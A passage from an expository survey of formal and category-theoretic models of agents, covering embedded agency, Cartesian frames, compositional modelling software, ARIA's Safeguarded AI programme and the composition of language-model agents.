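In every row, the room's next temperature is among those considered possible in the next state, as the definition requires. Readings outside the second column satisfy the condition automatically, because its left side is then empty. The remaining two states, "on, hot" and "off, cold", can occur only at the start, so we can give them the empty set.

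The thermostat loses some information in the first row. A perfect reasoner would know that the room is now mild, but the thermostat can't be certain because it also reaches "on, cold" when the room has stayed cold. If it also stored its previous setting, it could always be certain, since the last temperature and setting determine the present temperature. But the extra memory wouldn't change the heating, so in this example better beliefs don't improve regulation.

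*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) claims that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". Under this definition, whether it does can depend on timing. If the room outputs the temperature it has just reached, the original two-state thermostat settles into a cycle of four joint states, with ψ(on) = {cold, mild} and ψ(off) = {mild, hot}. The thermostat is then a good regulator for the goal of never heating a hot room or leaving the heater off in a cold one.

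### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a related result, the internal model principle. Roughly, a controller that can cancel a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates this using maps between systems. There, one system models another if the first is a coarse-grained version of the second, meaning that a map from the second onto the first respects the updates.

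Baltieri and colleagues start with a plant, a controller and an environment that changes by itself. They assume that the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there, and that the controller then stops depending on the plant. It follows that the controller models the whole system. The traditional conclusion, that the controller models the environment, also requires each environment state to occur together with exactly one state of the plant and controller, an assumption they find hard to justify.

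Suppose a room stays mild if the heater is on every night and off every day. The environment is a repeating week of seven days and seven nights, and the controller is a timer that alternates between on and off. A map from the environment's states to the timer's states sends all seven nights to "on" and all seven days to "off". Reversing the map turns "on" into the belief that it is one of the seven nights. Baltieri and colleagues prove that reversing such a map always gives a consistent Bayesian interpretation, with beliefs represented by sets of possible states instead of probabilities.

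However, the timer ignores its observations, and the beliefs of its two states never overlap. The controllers covered by the principle are therefore a special case of systems with beliefs. The principle doesn't cover the thermostat, because "on" can lead to "on" or "off" depending on the reading.

### Interpreting behaviour alone

The interpretations so far depend on a machine's internal states. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) uses only the machine's behaviour, given by a behaviour tree with random outputs. It pairs this behaviour with an imagined environment that includes a success signal hidden from the machine. The machine has the goal and beliefs expressed by this environment if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once.

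Suppose only one of a boiler's two buttons starts it, and the probability that it is the left one is 0.6. A device may press twice and never learns whether the boiler has started. Pressing left and then right always works. After the first press, an ordinary Bayesian would still give the left button a probability of 0.6, so pressing right would look like a mistake. It makes sense if we read the device as believing that its first press failed. It has been proved in general that if we update the imagined environment on the signals and on the absence of success, the device's remaining behaviour is still optimal for the updated environment.

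This can fail when memory is limited. A device that can't remember its first press does best by pressing left with probability 0.6 each time, which succeeds with probability 0.76. After a failed left press it should always press right, but it still presses left with probability 0.6, so no single belief, updated in this way, explains both presses.

### Can anything be read as an agent?

Every system has an interpretation of this kind, since we can imagine an environment in which success is certain whatever the system does. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system is the only optimal one for some environment exactly when it is deterministic. A random system is never the only optimal one, because its chance of success is an average over deterministic systems, at least one of which must do at least as well.

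The 2021 and 2022 definitions are nearly as permissive for deterministic machines. We can let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's own state, driven by random inputs, and interpret the machine as always certain of it. For the thermostat, "on" then means certainty that the last extreme reading was cold. If we define the reward so that the machine earns it for whatever it does in each state, its outputs are optimal. A thermostat with the opposite rule also counts as an agent by the same construction.

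Virgo and colleagues apply their 2025 theorem to a doorstop. It has one state, so its belief is always the whole regulating set. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs narrow as evidence comes in. Most systems that interest them fall between the two. They accept that the doorstop has a model but call it trivial. They explain robots that do tasks with no apparent model in the same way.

Their broader reply is that the observer supplies the interpretation, choosing what to treat as the agent, where its boundary lies, what its goal is, and which regulating set explains its success. The dynamics then determine whether this interpretation is consistent, which we can test. The reply is coherent, but it means these theorems cannot be used to find agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper by McGregor and colleagues, questions whether we can in principle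 tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour.

### Better and worse interpretations

Even if every system has an interpretation, some interpretations may be more useful than others. Dennett's test is whether treating the system as an agent improves our predictions. The interpretation in which a machine is certain of its own state fails this test, because we need the full transition table to write it down. But if we know that a complicated controller has the goal of keeping a room between 19 and 25 degrees, we could predict much of what it does without knowing its circuits. Biehl and Virgo test for consistency instead, but they point to a method by Orseau, McGill and Legg for comparing the predictions numerically.

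We could also ask how much the beliefs depend on the machine's state. This separates the detective from the doorstop, and the thermostat that stores its last reading from the one that doesn't. Precise beliefs are not enough. If we want a hot room, the thermostat with the opposite rule is a good regulator once the room is hot and the heater is on, and ψ(on) = {hot}. This belief is certain and correct, but the thermostat's state never changes, so its belief never changes either, just like the doorstop's.

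Competence at many tasks is stronger evidence. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that a model of the environment can be recovered from the behaviour of an agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to agents that randomize their actions or see only part of their environment. The recovery can fail if the agent doesn't need the information. For example, if every state of the world looks the same to the agent, the best policies don't depend on how the states change.

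A system's history may also favour one interpretation, for example because a designer intended it or evolution selected for it. For organisms, Virgo and colleagues suggest a good set that contains all the states in which the organism still exists. This choice wouldn't give the thermostat a goal, since it survives equally well in a cold room.

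## Whether the models fit embedded agents

To interpret a machine as an agent, we first have to decide where the machine ends. Demski and Garrabrant show why this is hard by contrasting Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. They say a theory of Emmy has to explain how she can choose an action when the choice is part of the world, model a world larger than herself, trust a successor, and keep her own parts working towards her goals.

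### Four difficulties

An agent chooses an action by comparing what would happen under each option. But an agent that knows its own program may be able to prove which option it will take. The other options then have probability 0, so the probability of a result given one of them is 0/0, which is undefined.

In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a program can take $5 or $10 and receives the amount it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise, it takes $10. Let P be the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0".

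1. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and the program takes $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true too, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and this can itself be proved. By Löb's theorem, any statement with this property has a proof.
4. So P has a proof, and the program takes $5.

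Modelling the world is difficult for Emmy because she is smaller than it. Bayesian learning starts with a list of hypotheses and discards those that conflict with the evidence, and its usual guarantees assume that the list includes the true one. Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis. Her model can also change the world, as when a construction team sees a map of an unfinished road and builds the road differently, which makes the map wrong.

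Emmy might also build a more capable successor, which would have to respect her goals in situations she cannot understand. Improving herself raises the same problem, since her future self is another part of her environment. Finally, her parts may acquire goals of their own, as could happen if a search for a system that makes good pizza found one that enjoys kneading dough.

### The argument for categorical foundations

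At a 2021 summit of AI safety researchers and category theorists, John Baez suggested modelling agents as open systems. As Hirsh, in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, reports, Baez contrasted a Turing machine, which receives one input and then runs on its own, with a phone, which constantly exchanges signals. We can expand his suggestion into an argument with four premises:

- An agent is a system with an interface.
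- Wiring an agent to its environment makes a single system.
- The behaviour of that system follows from the behaviour of its parts.
- Agents can contain smaller agents, as boxes contain boxes.

If all four hold, the theory of open systems already covers embedded agents.

### Interfaces and copies

Some agents clearly have interfaces. *Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)* (2024) derives an agent's interface from the commands that a computer system accepts. For simple arithmetic, the commands correspond to the polynomial {+, ×}y² + {−}y + ℝ, because addition and multiplication take two arguments, negation takes one, and a number takes none.

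Emmy's case is harder, partly because the world may contain copies of her. Suppose two robots run the same program, have had the same experiences, and play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether each robot should choose as if it were steering both. If we model the robots as two players in an open game, each player's context fixes the other's strategy, so both defect. We could instead attach one controller to both robots through a copying optic, like the one that gave two appearances of a neural network the same weights. This controller can choose only between joint cooperation and joint defection, so it cooperates. Both diagrams are valid in the theory, which doesn't determine which is right.

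A defender of these models can reply that an interface is only a description, which we can revise. Spivak's polynomial trees let the interface change over time. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames go further, because their definition doesn't mention inputs or outputs.

### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) starts with a set W of possible worlds. A frame over W consists of a set A of ways the agent could be, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a function A × E → W, which gives the world that results from each combination. In the main example, the agent may or may not carry an umbrella, and the weather may be rainy or sunny.

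| Agent | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| no umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| umbrella only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| umbrella only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

An agent that cannot see the weather has only the first two rows, while an agent that can see it has all four.

An agent controls a property of worlds if every entry in some row has the property and every entry in some other row lacks it. Both agents control whether they carry an umbrella, but only the agent with four rows controls whether its umbrella matches the weather.

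An agent observes a property S if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, there is a row a that matches a₀ wherever a's entry has S and matches a₁ everywhere else. The agent with four rows observes rain. For example, its row "umbrella only in rain" matches "umbrella" when it rains and "no umbrella" when it doesn't. The agent with two rows has no such row, so it does not observe rain.

If E is not empty, no agent can both observe and control the same property S. Suppose S is observable and some column has an entry with S, in row a₀, and an entry without S, in row a₁. Observability requires a row that matches a₁ wherever its own entry has S and matches a₀ everywhere else. If that row's entry in this column has S, it equals a₁'s entry, which lacks S. If it lacks S, it equals a₀'s entry, which has S. Both cases are impossible, so the entries in each column either all have S or all lack it. But if the agent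 controls S, every column has both kinds of entry.

Unlike a lens, a frame has no time or states. Each row is a complete policy, and each entry can be a whole history. We can make a frame from the thermostat and the room in which the rows are possible thermostats, the columns are starting temperatures, and the entries are the resulting histories. This frame omits the update rules that produced those histories. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the result about observation and control suggests how to recover an order in time, since what an agent observes must come "before" what it controls.

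Maps between frames also differ from lenses. A map from (A, E) to (B, F) consists of functions g: A → B and h: F → E such that a and h(f) always produce the same world as g(a) and f. Like a lens, it has a forward and a backward part, but the backward part cannot depend on a, and a lens has no equation to satisfy. There is a map from the frame with two rows to the frame with four, but none back, which fits the idea that an agent that can see the weather is stronger.

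### Drawing the boundary elsewhere

We can divide the same four worlds in other ways. If we count the weather as part of the agent, the table has four rows and one column, and the agent controls every property that distinguishes the worlds but observes none of those properties. If we count the umbrella as part of the environment, the table has one row and four columns, and the agent observes everything and controls nothing.

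A frame can also include worlds in which the agent never exists. Garrabrant adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so every row has the same entry in that column. The agent then controls nothing, although it can still ensure that it carries an umbrella if there is no meteor. An agent that stops existing is harder to model with polynomial trees, as we saw with the stem cell.

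Frames also let us define agents within agents. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* defines one agent as a subagent of another if it plays a game whose outcomes are the other's options. More exactly, there must be a frame whose entries are rows of the larger agent's frame, such that replacing each entry with the full row gives the smaller agent's frame, apart from duplicate rows and columns.

If the agent with four rows commits to ignoring the weather, only its first two rows remain, so the agent that cannot see the weather is its subagent. Now suppose Ann decides whether to take an umbrella when it rains, and Bob makes that decision when it is sunny. Together they can choose any of the four policies. Ann alone has two options, and her environment includes Bob's decision as well as the weather. She is a subagent of the pair, so the definition of a subagent covers both an agent after a commitment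 and a member of a team.

However, a frame still contains a function from the agent's choices to worlds, which Emmy lacks. We can write the $5 and $10 problem as a frame with two rows and the correct result in each, but the program still needs a way to find out what is in the table. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes free choice among options as its starting point and sets aside what the agent will or should choose. Frames let us draw the boundary in many places, but they don't give us a reason to prefer one.

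### A moving pattern in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A three-by-three block of cells is a Moore machine with 2⁹ = 512 states. Its next state depends on the 16 cells around it, and only its 8 outer cells affect its neighbours. Its interface is therefore 256y^65,536.

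A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after twelve steps it has completely left the block in which it started. If we cover the grid with such blocks and wire them together, we get a correct model of the whole grid, but no block in the model is the glider, because the glider passes from block to block.

We could use a box that moves diagonally at the glider's speed. This works until something hits the glider, which may then break up while the box continues along its path. To follow the pattern, we need a rule for deciding which cells at one moment are the same glider as certain cells earlier, and a wiring diagram doesn't supply one.

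Frames don't require an object that persists over time. The rows could be the possible starting contents of a region, the columns those of the rest of the grid, and the entries the resulting histories. But some surroundings would destroy any glider, so, as with the meteor, the agent could ensure very little about the future unless we restricted the columns.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, study agents inside worlds of this kind. They call a world universal-local if it can carry out any computation and every cell follows the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. An embedded automaton uses three finite sets of cells, for its input, output and internal state. One function determines its output, and another updates its internal state.

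Lewandowski and colleagues' result depends on the boundary of an automaton's internal state, which consists of the other cells that affect that state within a given number of steps. In the Game of Life, the boundary of a single cell has 8 cells for one step and 24 for two. They prove that if, for some number of steps, the boundary is exactly the automaton's input, there is a definite division between the automaton and its environment. The environment is then a partially observable Markov decision process, and the automaton acts on it as a policy with memory.

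So an agent can have a well-defined interface even in a world where the same rule governs every cell. But the theorem assumes that the input surrounds the internal state. Any finite block of cells, even one that stays empty, meets this condition if we count the cells around it as its input, so the condition doesn't identify agents. The three sets of cells are also fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover the glider, which moves.

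### From the whole back to the parts

The argument is correct that wiring two machines together makes one system. But Emmy starts inside a system that is already running, and she needs to know how the rest of it would respond to actions she may never take.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of model. One predicts observations from actions, another predicts actions from observations, and the third predicts the sequence of actions and observations that the agent and environment actually produce together. In each model, two histories lead to the same state if they give the same predictions.

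In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random and another leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading. If readings are correct 75% of the time, each one multiplies or divides the odds on the bit by 3. An agent that kept leaving the bit alone could reach infinitely many odds, so a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But their controller always resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice. It gets at most three readings of the same bit, so the odds can take only the seven values 1/27, 1/9, 1/3, 1, 3, 9 and 27, and the joint model is finite. Baltieri and colleagues prove that a joint model of this kind determines how the environment responds along histories that the interaction can produce. In general, it doesn't determine the other responses.

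In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) find a related problem in a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and observations as one sequence. If an adversary chooses the actions, this agent can fail to learn that its environment copies each action back to it. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would cause this failure. They also prove that, after a standard rescaling of its probabilities, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment.

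The theory still works for a designer despite these results, because a designer who has written down both machines can replace one and calculate what the other does. Emmy cannot do this, because nobody has given her a description of the environment as a separate machine.

### Limited computation and self-reference

The behaviour of a whole system is often determined by the behaviour of its parts, although lax composition can miss some of it. An agent may still be unable to calculate the whole's behaviour. The update function of a Moore machine can be any function, even an uncomputable one, and the theory does not measure how long a step takes.

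These models can represent limited memory, because we can limit an agent's number of states. An agent with n states in an environment with m states is part of a system with nm joint states, so it cannot have a separate state for each unless m is 1. The two-state thermostat, for example, cannot keep track of all six joint states. Lewandowski and colleagues similarly prove that every embedded automaton has some input-output sequences that it cannot produce. They also propose interactivity as a goal for agents with limited memory. It measures how much simpler an agent's future behaviour is to describe if we know its past. They approximate it using the agent's prediction errors and prove that, by this measure, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

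Demski and Garrabrant are mainly concerned with uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. An agent might know the laws of physics and the starting state of its world exactly and still be unable to work out what will happen. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. Logical induction, one attempt to drop this assumption, requires only that no quickly computable betting strategy can exploit the reasoner's beliefs. The polynomial and lens constructions have no counterpart to this requirement.

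Self-reference does appear in the theory. Suppose the road can go left or right, and the construction team always does the opposite of what the map shows. If the map and the road had to match at the same moment, there would be no consistent answer, as with the thermostat and the metal plate. A delay removes the contradiction, but the map is then wrong at every step.

Randomness can also avoid the contradiction. Suppose the map gives a probability x that the road goes left. The team builds the road on the right if x is above ½, builds it on the left if x is below ½, and tosses a coin if x is exactly ½. A map that gives x = ½ is then accurate. Reflective oracles use this idea. They are imaginary devices that answer questions about machines with access to the same device, and they randomise when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

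*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why AIXI needs something like this. AIXI is not part of any environment it considers, so it also leaves out environments that contain another AIXI. With reflective oracles, the agent and its environment can be equally powerful. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate such an agent better and better as it runs, but they note that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

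Two Moore machines can be copies of each other without any such device, because neither has to contain a model of the other. An interpretation map may let an observer attribute to one machine beliefs about the other, but it doesn't explain how a machine should form accurate beliefs.

### Nested agents and successors

Boxes in a wiring diagram nest consistently, so they are a natural way to describe organisations. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a personal assistant who is a subagent of both a sales department and the corporation it belongs to. The assistant could also sit on a committee drawn from several departments. A wiring diagram cannot show the sales department and the committee as two separate boxes that both contain the assistant, but agents can overlap in the theory of Cartesian frames.

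Two agents can even be subagents of each other, whereas two boxes cannot contain each other. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob choose. She is a subagent of the team of Alice and Bob. If she commits to not delegating, she has the same two options as the team and nobody else affects the outcome, so the team is equivalent to the committed Alice. The committed Alice is a subagent of the original Alice, so the team is too.

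Nesting also doesn't keep the goals of the parts in line with those of the whole. Demski and Garrabrant describe a house-building agent with a part that cares only about stairs. We can wire in such a part whatever its goal is. Contracts on the parts are more useful here, because they combine into a guarantee for the whole.

Observation alone may not show that a part will keep to its contract. Suppose a part must always output 1. Some programs output 1 for a very long time and then output 0, and the longest such delay among programs of length L grows faster with L than any computable function. For a Moore machine with n states and no inputs, n outputs of 1 prove that it will always output 1, because it visits every state it will ever reach within its first n steps. But a machine with 300 bits of memory can have 2³⁰⁰ states, about 10⁹⁰, so this test would take too long to be useful.

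An agent could likewise require its successor to satisfy a contract. But the agent has to write the contract in its own concepts, and the successor will face situations those concepts don't cover. The theory can describe replacing one system with another, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to trust the new one.

### Views from the agent foundations community

Agent foundations is a research programme that developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and seeks a mathematical account of agency. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to science rather than engineering. They hope a better understanding of agency will eventually make it easier to align AI systems with human goals, but they don't claim that each open problem corresponds to a particular way an AI system could fail.

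The programme has critics within AI safety. *We are confused about agency* objects to one of its common slogans, which people usually offer as a reason to delay AI until mathematicians have done certain research. The essay argues that the slogan also signals membership in a group.

The 2021 summit brought members of this community together with category theorists. Hirsh, a category theorist who recorded the event, noticed that when safety researchers posed a problem, the reply was often to question its concepts. When somebody wanted to control AI, for instance, the response was to ask whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with these replies but heard no explicit attempt to then provide tools for the original problems. He suggested another summit to test whether any of the proposed abstractions were suited to those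 problems.

In a LessWrong discussion about whether mathematics is ready to describe goals and roles, one participant counted Baez's work on black-boxing among several pieces that seem to point in the right direction, though more by chance than by coordinated effort. Another was optimistic that such work would eventually lead to serious insights about agency, but considered it a small part of the work needed, most of which has not been done. Both thought practical improvements were still far off.

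## Software, applications and evidence of use

Most software based on these theories is for designers who already know a system's parts and want to build and analyse the whole.

### AlgebraicJulia

AlgebraicJulia is a family of packages written in Julia, a programming language for scientific computing. Its core package, Catlab, stores a wiring diagram as a small database with tables for boxes, ports and wires. Such a database is a functor to Set, like the company database in the first section. Another package, AlgebraicDynamics, fills the boxes with differential equations or discrete machines and works out the equations for the whole system.

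The main example in Libkind, Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Operadic Modeling of Dynamical Systems*, is an epidemic in three cities. Each city has S susceptible, I infected and R recovered people, with

dS/dt = −βSI, dI/dt = βSI − γI and dR/dt = γI,

plus terms for people who arrive and leave. The whole model has nine variables. An input port can receive several wires, whose values add up, so travellers from two cities can arrive in a third.

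The diagram and the contents of its boxes are separate data, so either can change without the other. Libkind and colleagues added a quarantined group to each city without changing the diagram, and the peak of the epidemic fell. They then rewired the original cities. When infected people could travel directly from city 1 to city 3, the peak in city 3 came earlier. When city 3 had no incoming wires, nobody there fell ill. The diagram alone implies that an isolated city is independent of the others, so the computer can simulate it separately.

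The second example joins the food webs of a river and its banks, which share a population of hawks. Because the systems form an operad algebra, the modeller can join the diagrams before or after filling in the equations and get the same result. The third example, a grid of cells that exchange heat with their neighbours, reproduces a standard method for solving the heat equation.

Libkind and colleagues argue that without this separation, adding a city takes many coordinated changes to the code, which is slow and error-prone. This is plausible, but they did not compare how long the model takes to build each way, and nine equations are few enough to write by hand.

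### A theorem about solving equations

The same paper also proves a new compositionality theorem for Euler's method, which solves dx/dt = v(x) approximately by replacing x with x + hv(x) at each step of length h. When systems share variables, applying the method to the parts and then joining them gives the same result as joining them first and then applying it. This is because joining adds the rates, and h times a sum of rates is the sum of h times each rate. An earlier result covers directed diagrams.

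Libkind and colleagues point out that many standard numerical methods lack this property. The midpoint method, for example, takes half an Euler step, finds the rate there, and uses that rate for the whole step. Suppose the two salt tanks from the section on wiring diagrams hold 20 and 0 ounces, and we take one step of two minutes.

| Method | Large tank | Small tank |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, in either order | 19 | 10 |
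| midpoint, after connecting the tanks | 19.85 | 7.9 |
| midpoint, before connecting the tanks | 19.1 | 8 |

If we apply the midpoint method to each tank separately, the salt inflow halfway through the step isn't available, so the calculation uses the inflow from the start of the step. To get the full accuracy of such a method, we have to assemble the equations for the whole system first, and then we can no longer solve the parts independently. Libkind and colleagues hope to measure what is lost in these cases and use that measure to prove results about accuracy.

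### Epidemics and stock-flow models

A stock-flow model divides a population into stocks, such as infected people, and describes the flows between them. Baez reports in *Applied Category Theory for Modeling* that a team led by Nathaniel Osgood, who helped lead Canada's COVID modelling, extensively uses StockFlow, a package built on Catlab. This is the best evidence that people who need models for their own work have adopted the software. But the team also develops the package, so its use is weaker evidence that outsiders would choose it.

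Baez complains that an ordinary scientific model tends to be a single large program that only its authors understand. Its assumptions are hidden in algorithms, which makes them hard to inspect and the model hard to combine with others. In StockFlow, the model is a mathematical structure, and a separate functor turns it into something the computer can run, so the same model can run with or without randomness.

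Category theory plays a larger role in stratification, which splits stocks into finer ones. Suppose we split the epidemic model into young and old. One diagram describes the disease, with three stocks, one kind of infection and one kind of recovery. Another describes the age groups, with two groups, four kinds of infection (each group can infect itself or the other) and one kind of recovery per group. The pullback of the two diagrams pairs each part of one with every part of the same type in the other. It has 3 × 2 = 6 stocks, 1 × 4 = 4 infection flows and 1 × 2 = 2 recovery flows. A modeller who rewrote the equations by hand could easily forget one of the infection flows. The pullback gives the software an exact rule to follow, though it is a definition rather than a deep theorem, and database users would recognise it as a join.

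Other packages cover partial differential equations (Decapodes, led by James Fairbanks at the University of Florida) and models with many individual agents (AlgebraicRewriting). CatColab, a newer platform, lets scientists build models together without learning the mathematics. According to Baez, it implements ideas from double operadic systems theory, the framework of Libkind and Myers.

### The open game engine

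The open game engine lets an economist write a game as a program made from smaller games, in a language with Python-like syntax. Its developers at the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics are designing a successor in which every program is an optic, so that the language itself would carry payoffs backward.

This approach lets us change one component of a game and check the same strategies again. Suppose two bidders value a painting at 10 and 6, and each bids exactly that. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the first bidder gains 10 − 6 = 4 and neither bidder can do better, so these bids are an equilibrium. If the winner pays their own bid, the first bidder gains 0 but could gain 3 by bidding 7, so the same bids are not an equilibrium. Only the component that sets the payment differs between the two auctions. The same division suits smart contracts, which are programs that hold and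 pay out money by fixed rules, with the contract as one component and its users as the players.

To check an equilibrium in a composite game, the engine relies on the theory's rule for giving each part its context, so it uses more of the theory than its diagrams. Whether the result is useful depends on the payoffs and on the assumption that players respond to them optimally. In a post, the institute acknowledges that opinions on the usefulness of economic models vary widely, and argues that their usefulness depends partly on how people build them.

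### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the theory is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the original plan, an AI system would design a controller, such as one for a power grid, and prove that the controller satisfied a specification in a mathematical model of the world. A "gatekeeper" would check the proof before anyone used the controller.

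This plan needed a language for world models that could mix discrete, continuous and random behaviour. ARIA (2024) opened the programme's first funding call with £3.5 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 funded theory projects, including one on double categorical systems theory led by Myers and one on specification languages led by Capucci. Their joint output was to be a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages.

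*Systems Theory and Systems Practice Discussions* (2024), a record of a meeting in Oxford in March 2024, listed hybrid systems, the combination of nondeterminism with probability, and approximate ways of splitting a system into parts as open areas of research. One group at the meeting worked out a definition of random trajectories. Lynch and colleagues' 2026 paper uses clocks to address the same problem.

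In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon gain the necessary skills without it. ARIA planned instead to extend the toolkit to more kinds of system, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

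Baez, who was following the project from outside and apologised in advance for errors, wrote in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that the main project had also cut off all but a few of the theory teams. The three remaining parts were double operadic systems theory, software for programming with categories, and a set of example applications. Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were to write a 300-page account of the whole design by September 2026.

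The programme's revised thesis, from May 2026, still relies on this kind of mathematics. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann calls "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" the programme's bet, because Petri nets, circuits and program structures are all diagrams that one framework could represent. She compares the ambition to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970 and which led to SQL. Her thesis does not name double operadic systems theory, though it recommends a 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers.

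That paper concerns certificates, which are small mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. We can write one for the thermostat and the room by giving each joint state a number:

| (mild, off) | (cold, off) | (cold, on) | (mild, on) | (hot, on) | (hot, off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Whenever the room is not hot, the next state has a lower number. The room must therefore become hot within four steps, and a program can check this by looking at each state once. For a power grid, an AI system could search for the numbers while a small trusted program checked them. Capucci and Myers study how to combine related certificates, called Lyapunov functions, by assume-guarantee reasoning. The programme needs a compositionality theorem here because a certificate for a whole grid may be too large to find in one piece.

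In August 2026 ARIA still listed Myers's project as active, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Funding for tooling, which includes the theory, is fully allocated. By late 2026 the open call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page was for security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team would then attack the software. The page doesn't mention the 300-page account. A successful firewall would be strong evidence for formal verification but only weak evidence for the categorical theory, since engineers have verified such software without it. Ammann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which held up against expert attackers in a US defence programme.

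### Agents built on language models

Several papers from 2026 apply similar mathematics to software agents, in which a language model calls tools and exchanges messages with other programs. Polynomials are a natural way to describe an agent's interface, which consists of its outputs and the replies it accepts.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) compares networks of these agents with networks of genes. It defines an operad whose rules forbid some faulty connections, such as feeding a port data of the wrong type. It also gives a bound on errors when two components must both approve an action. If each component misses 10% of errors, both miss 1% when their failures are independent, but 10% when they fail on the same cases. Correlated failures are also the problem with the two thermostats that share a power supply. The calculation needs probability theory but no polynomials.

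Banu also states four theorems about how groups of agents scale, for example about when errors multiply. The theorems agree with the direction of published benchmark results but don't predict the numbers. The accompanying software passes 1,813 tests, which show that the code works as intended but not that agents built with it do better. Banu acknowledges that the operad guarantees only that the types fit, and that the quality of the combined behaviour has to be measured. In one case in Banu's own benchmarks, combining parts made things worse.

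Two other works are mainly theoretical. *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Yong Wang, 2026) breaks a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, into 20 basic operations and defines categories of transformers, agents and workflows, with coalgebras for them. It contains definitions and theorems but no experiments. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) treats an architecture as a set of rules for connecting modules, and an agent as a functor that fills in the modules. Two agents can then share an architecture but fill its modules differently. The paper describes reinforcement learning and AIXI, among others, in this way, but leaves the measurement of agents to later work. Smithe's structured active inference is at a similar stage.

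The most direct evidence of use comes from *$\lambda_A$* (2026), a paper that uses none of this machinery. It describes agents in a typed lambda calculus, a small formal language of functions. Its 42 proofs are complete and checked by the proof assistant Coq. The paper also applies its method to 835 agent configurations from GitHub, and reports that types caught real bugs that no existing framework detects.

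### Skills that are learned separately

In reinforcement learning, two policies can have matching types and still not combine safely. Georgios Bakirtzis and co-authors use category theory to study how a system can split a task into parts and reuse what it learns, and de los Riscos and colleagues single out their treatment of reusability and compositionality. Suppose one policy learns to pick up a cup and another learns to put it on a shelf. Their types match because the first ends, and the second begins, with a robot arm holding a cup. But the first policy may hold the cup by the rim, and the second may have practised only with cups held by the handle. To join them safely, we need to show that the first policy ends only in states from which the second can succeed, which is a contract of the kind described earlier.

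Banu cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which a model learned five programming skills together, including editing code and writing tests. The skills did not interfere with each other, and the average improvement over task-specific training was 18.7%. This supports the hope that skills combine well, but because the skills were trained jointly, it gives little reason to think that skills learned separately would combine without further practice.

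### Is good notation enough?

A defender of this work can argue that it doesn't need deep theorems to be useful. Codd's relational model succeeded largely because it gave people a clear language for data, and programs could then rearrange and check what they wrote. Similarly, the epidemic-modelling software lets a modeller swap parts, split populations and inspect assumptions. Theorems ensure that building a model in a different order doesn't change it, but users don't need to know about them.

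Critics can answer that engineers already have block-diagram tools and programmers already divide their code into modules with typed interfaces. The categorical versions have to improve on these, not just on a single tangled program, and the papers discussed here don't make that comparison. Learning a new framework also takes time. For language-model agents, there is more evidence for the ordinary type theory than for the polynomials.

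The comparison would not be hard to make. Two teams, one using StockFlow and the other ordinary code, could start from the same epidemic model, split the population by age, add a city and replace the disease model. We would count the hours and mistakes. AI systems that write code could change the result in either direction. They make it easier to rewrite a tangled program, which removes part of the reason for building models from reusable pieces. But they also produce models faster than people can read them, and a model with explicit parts and interfaces is easier to check.
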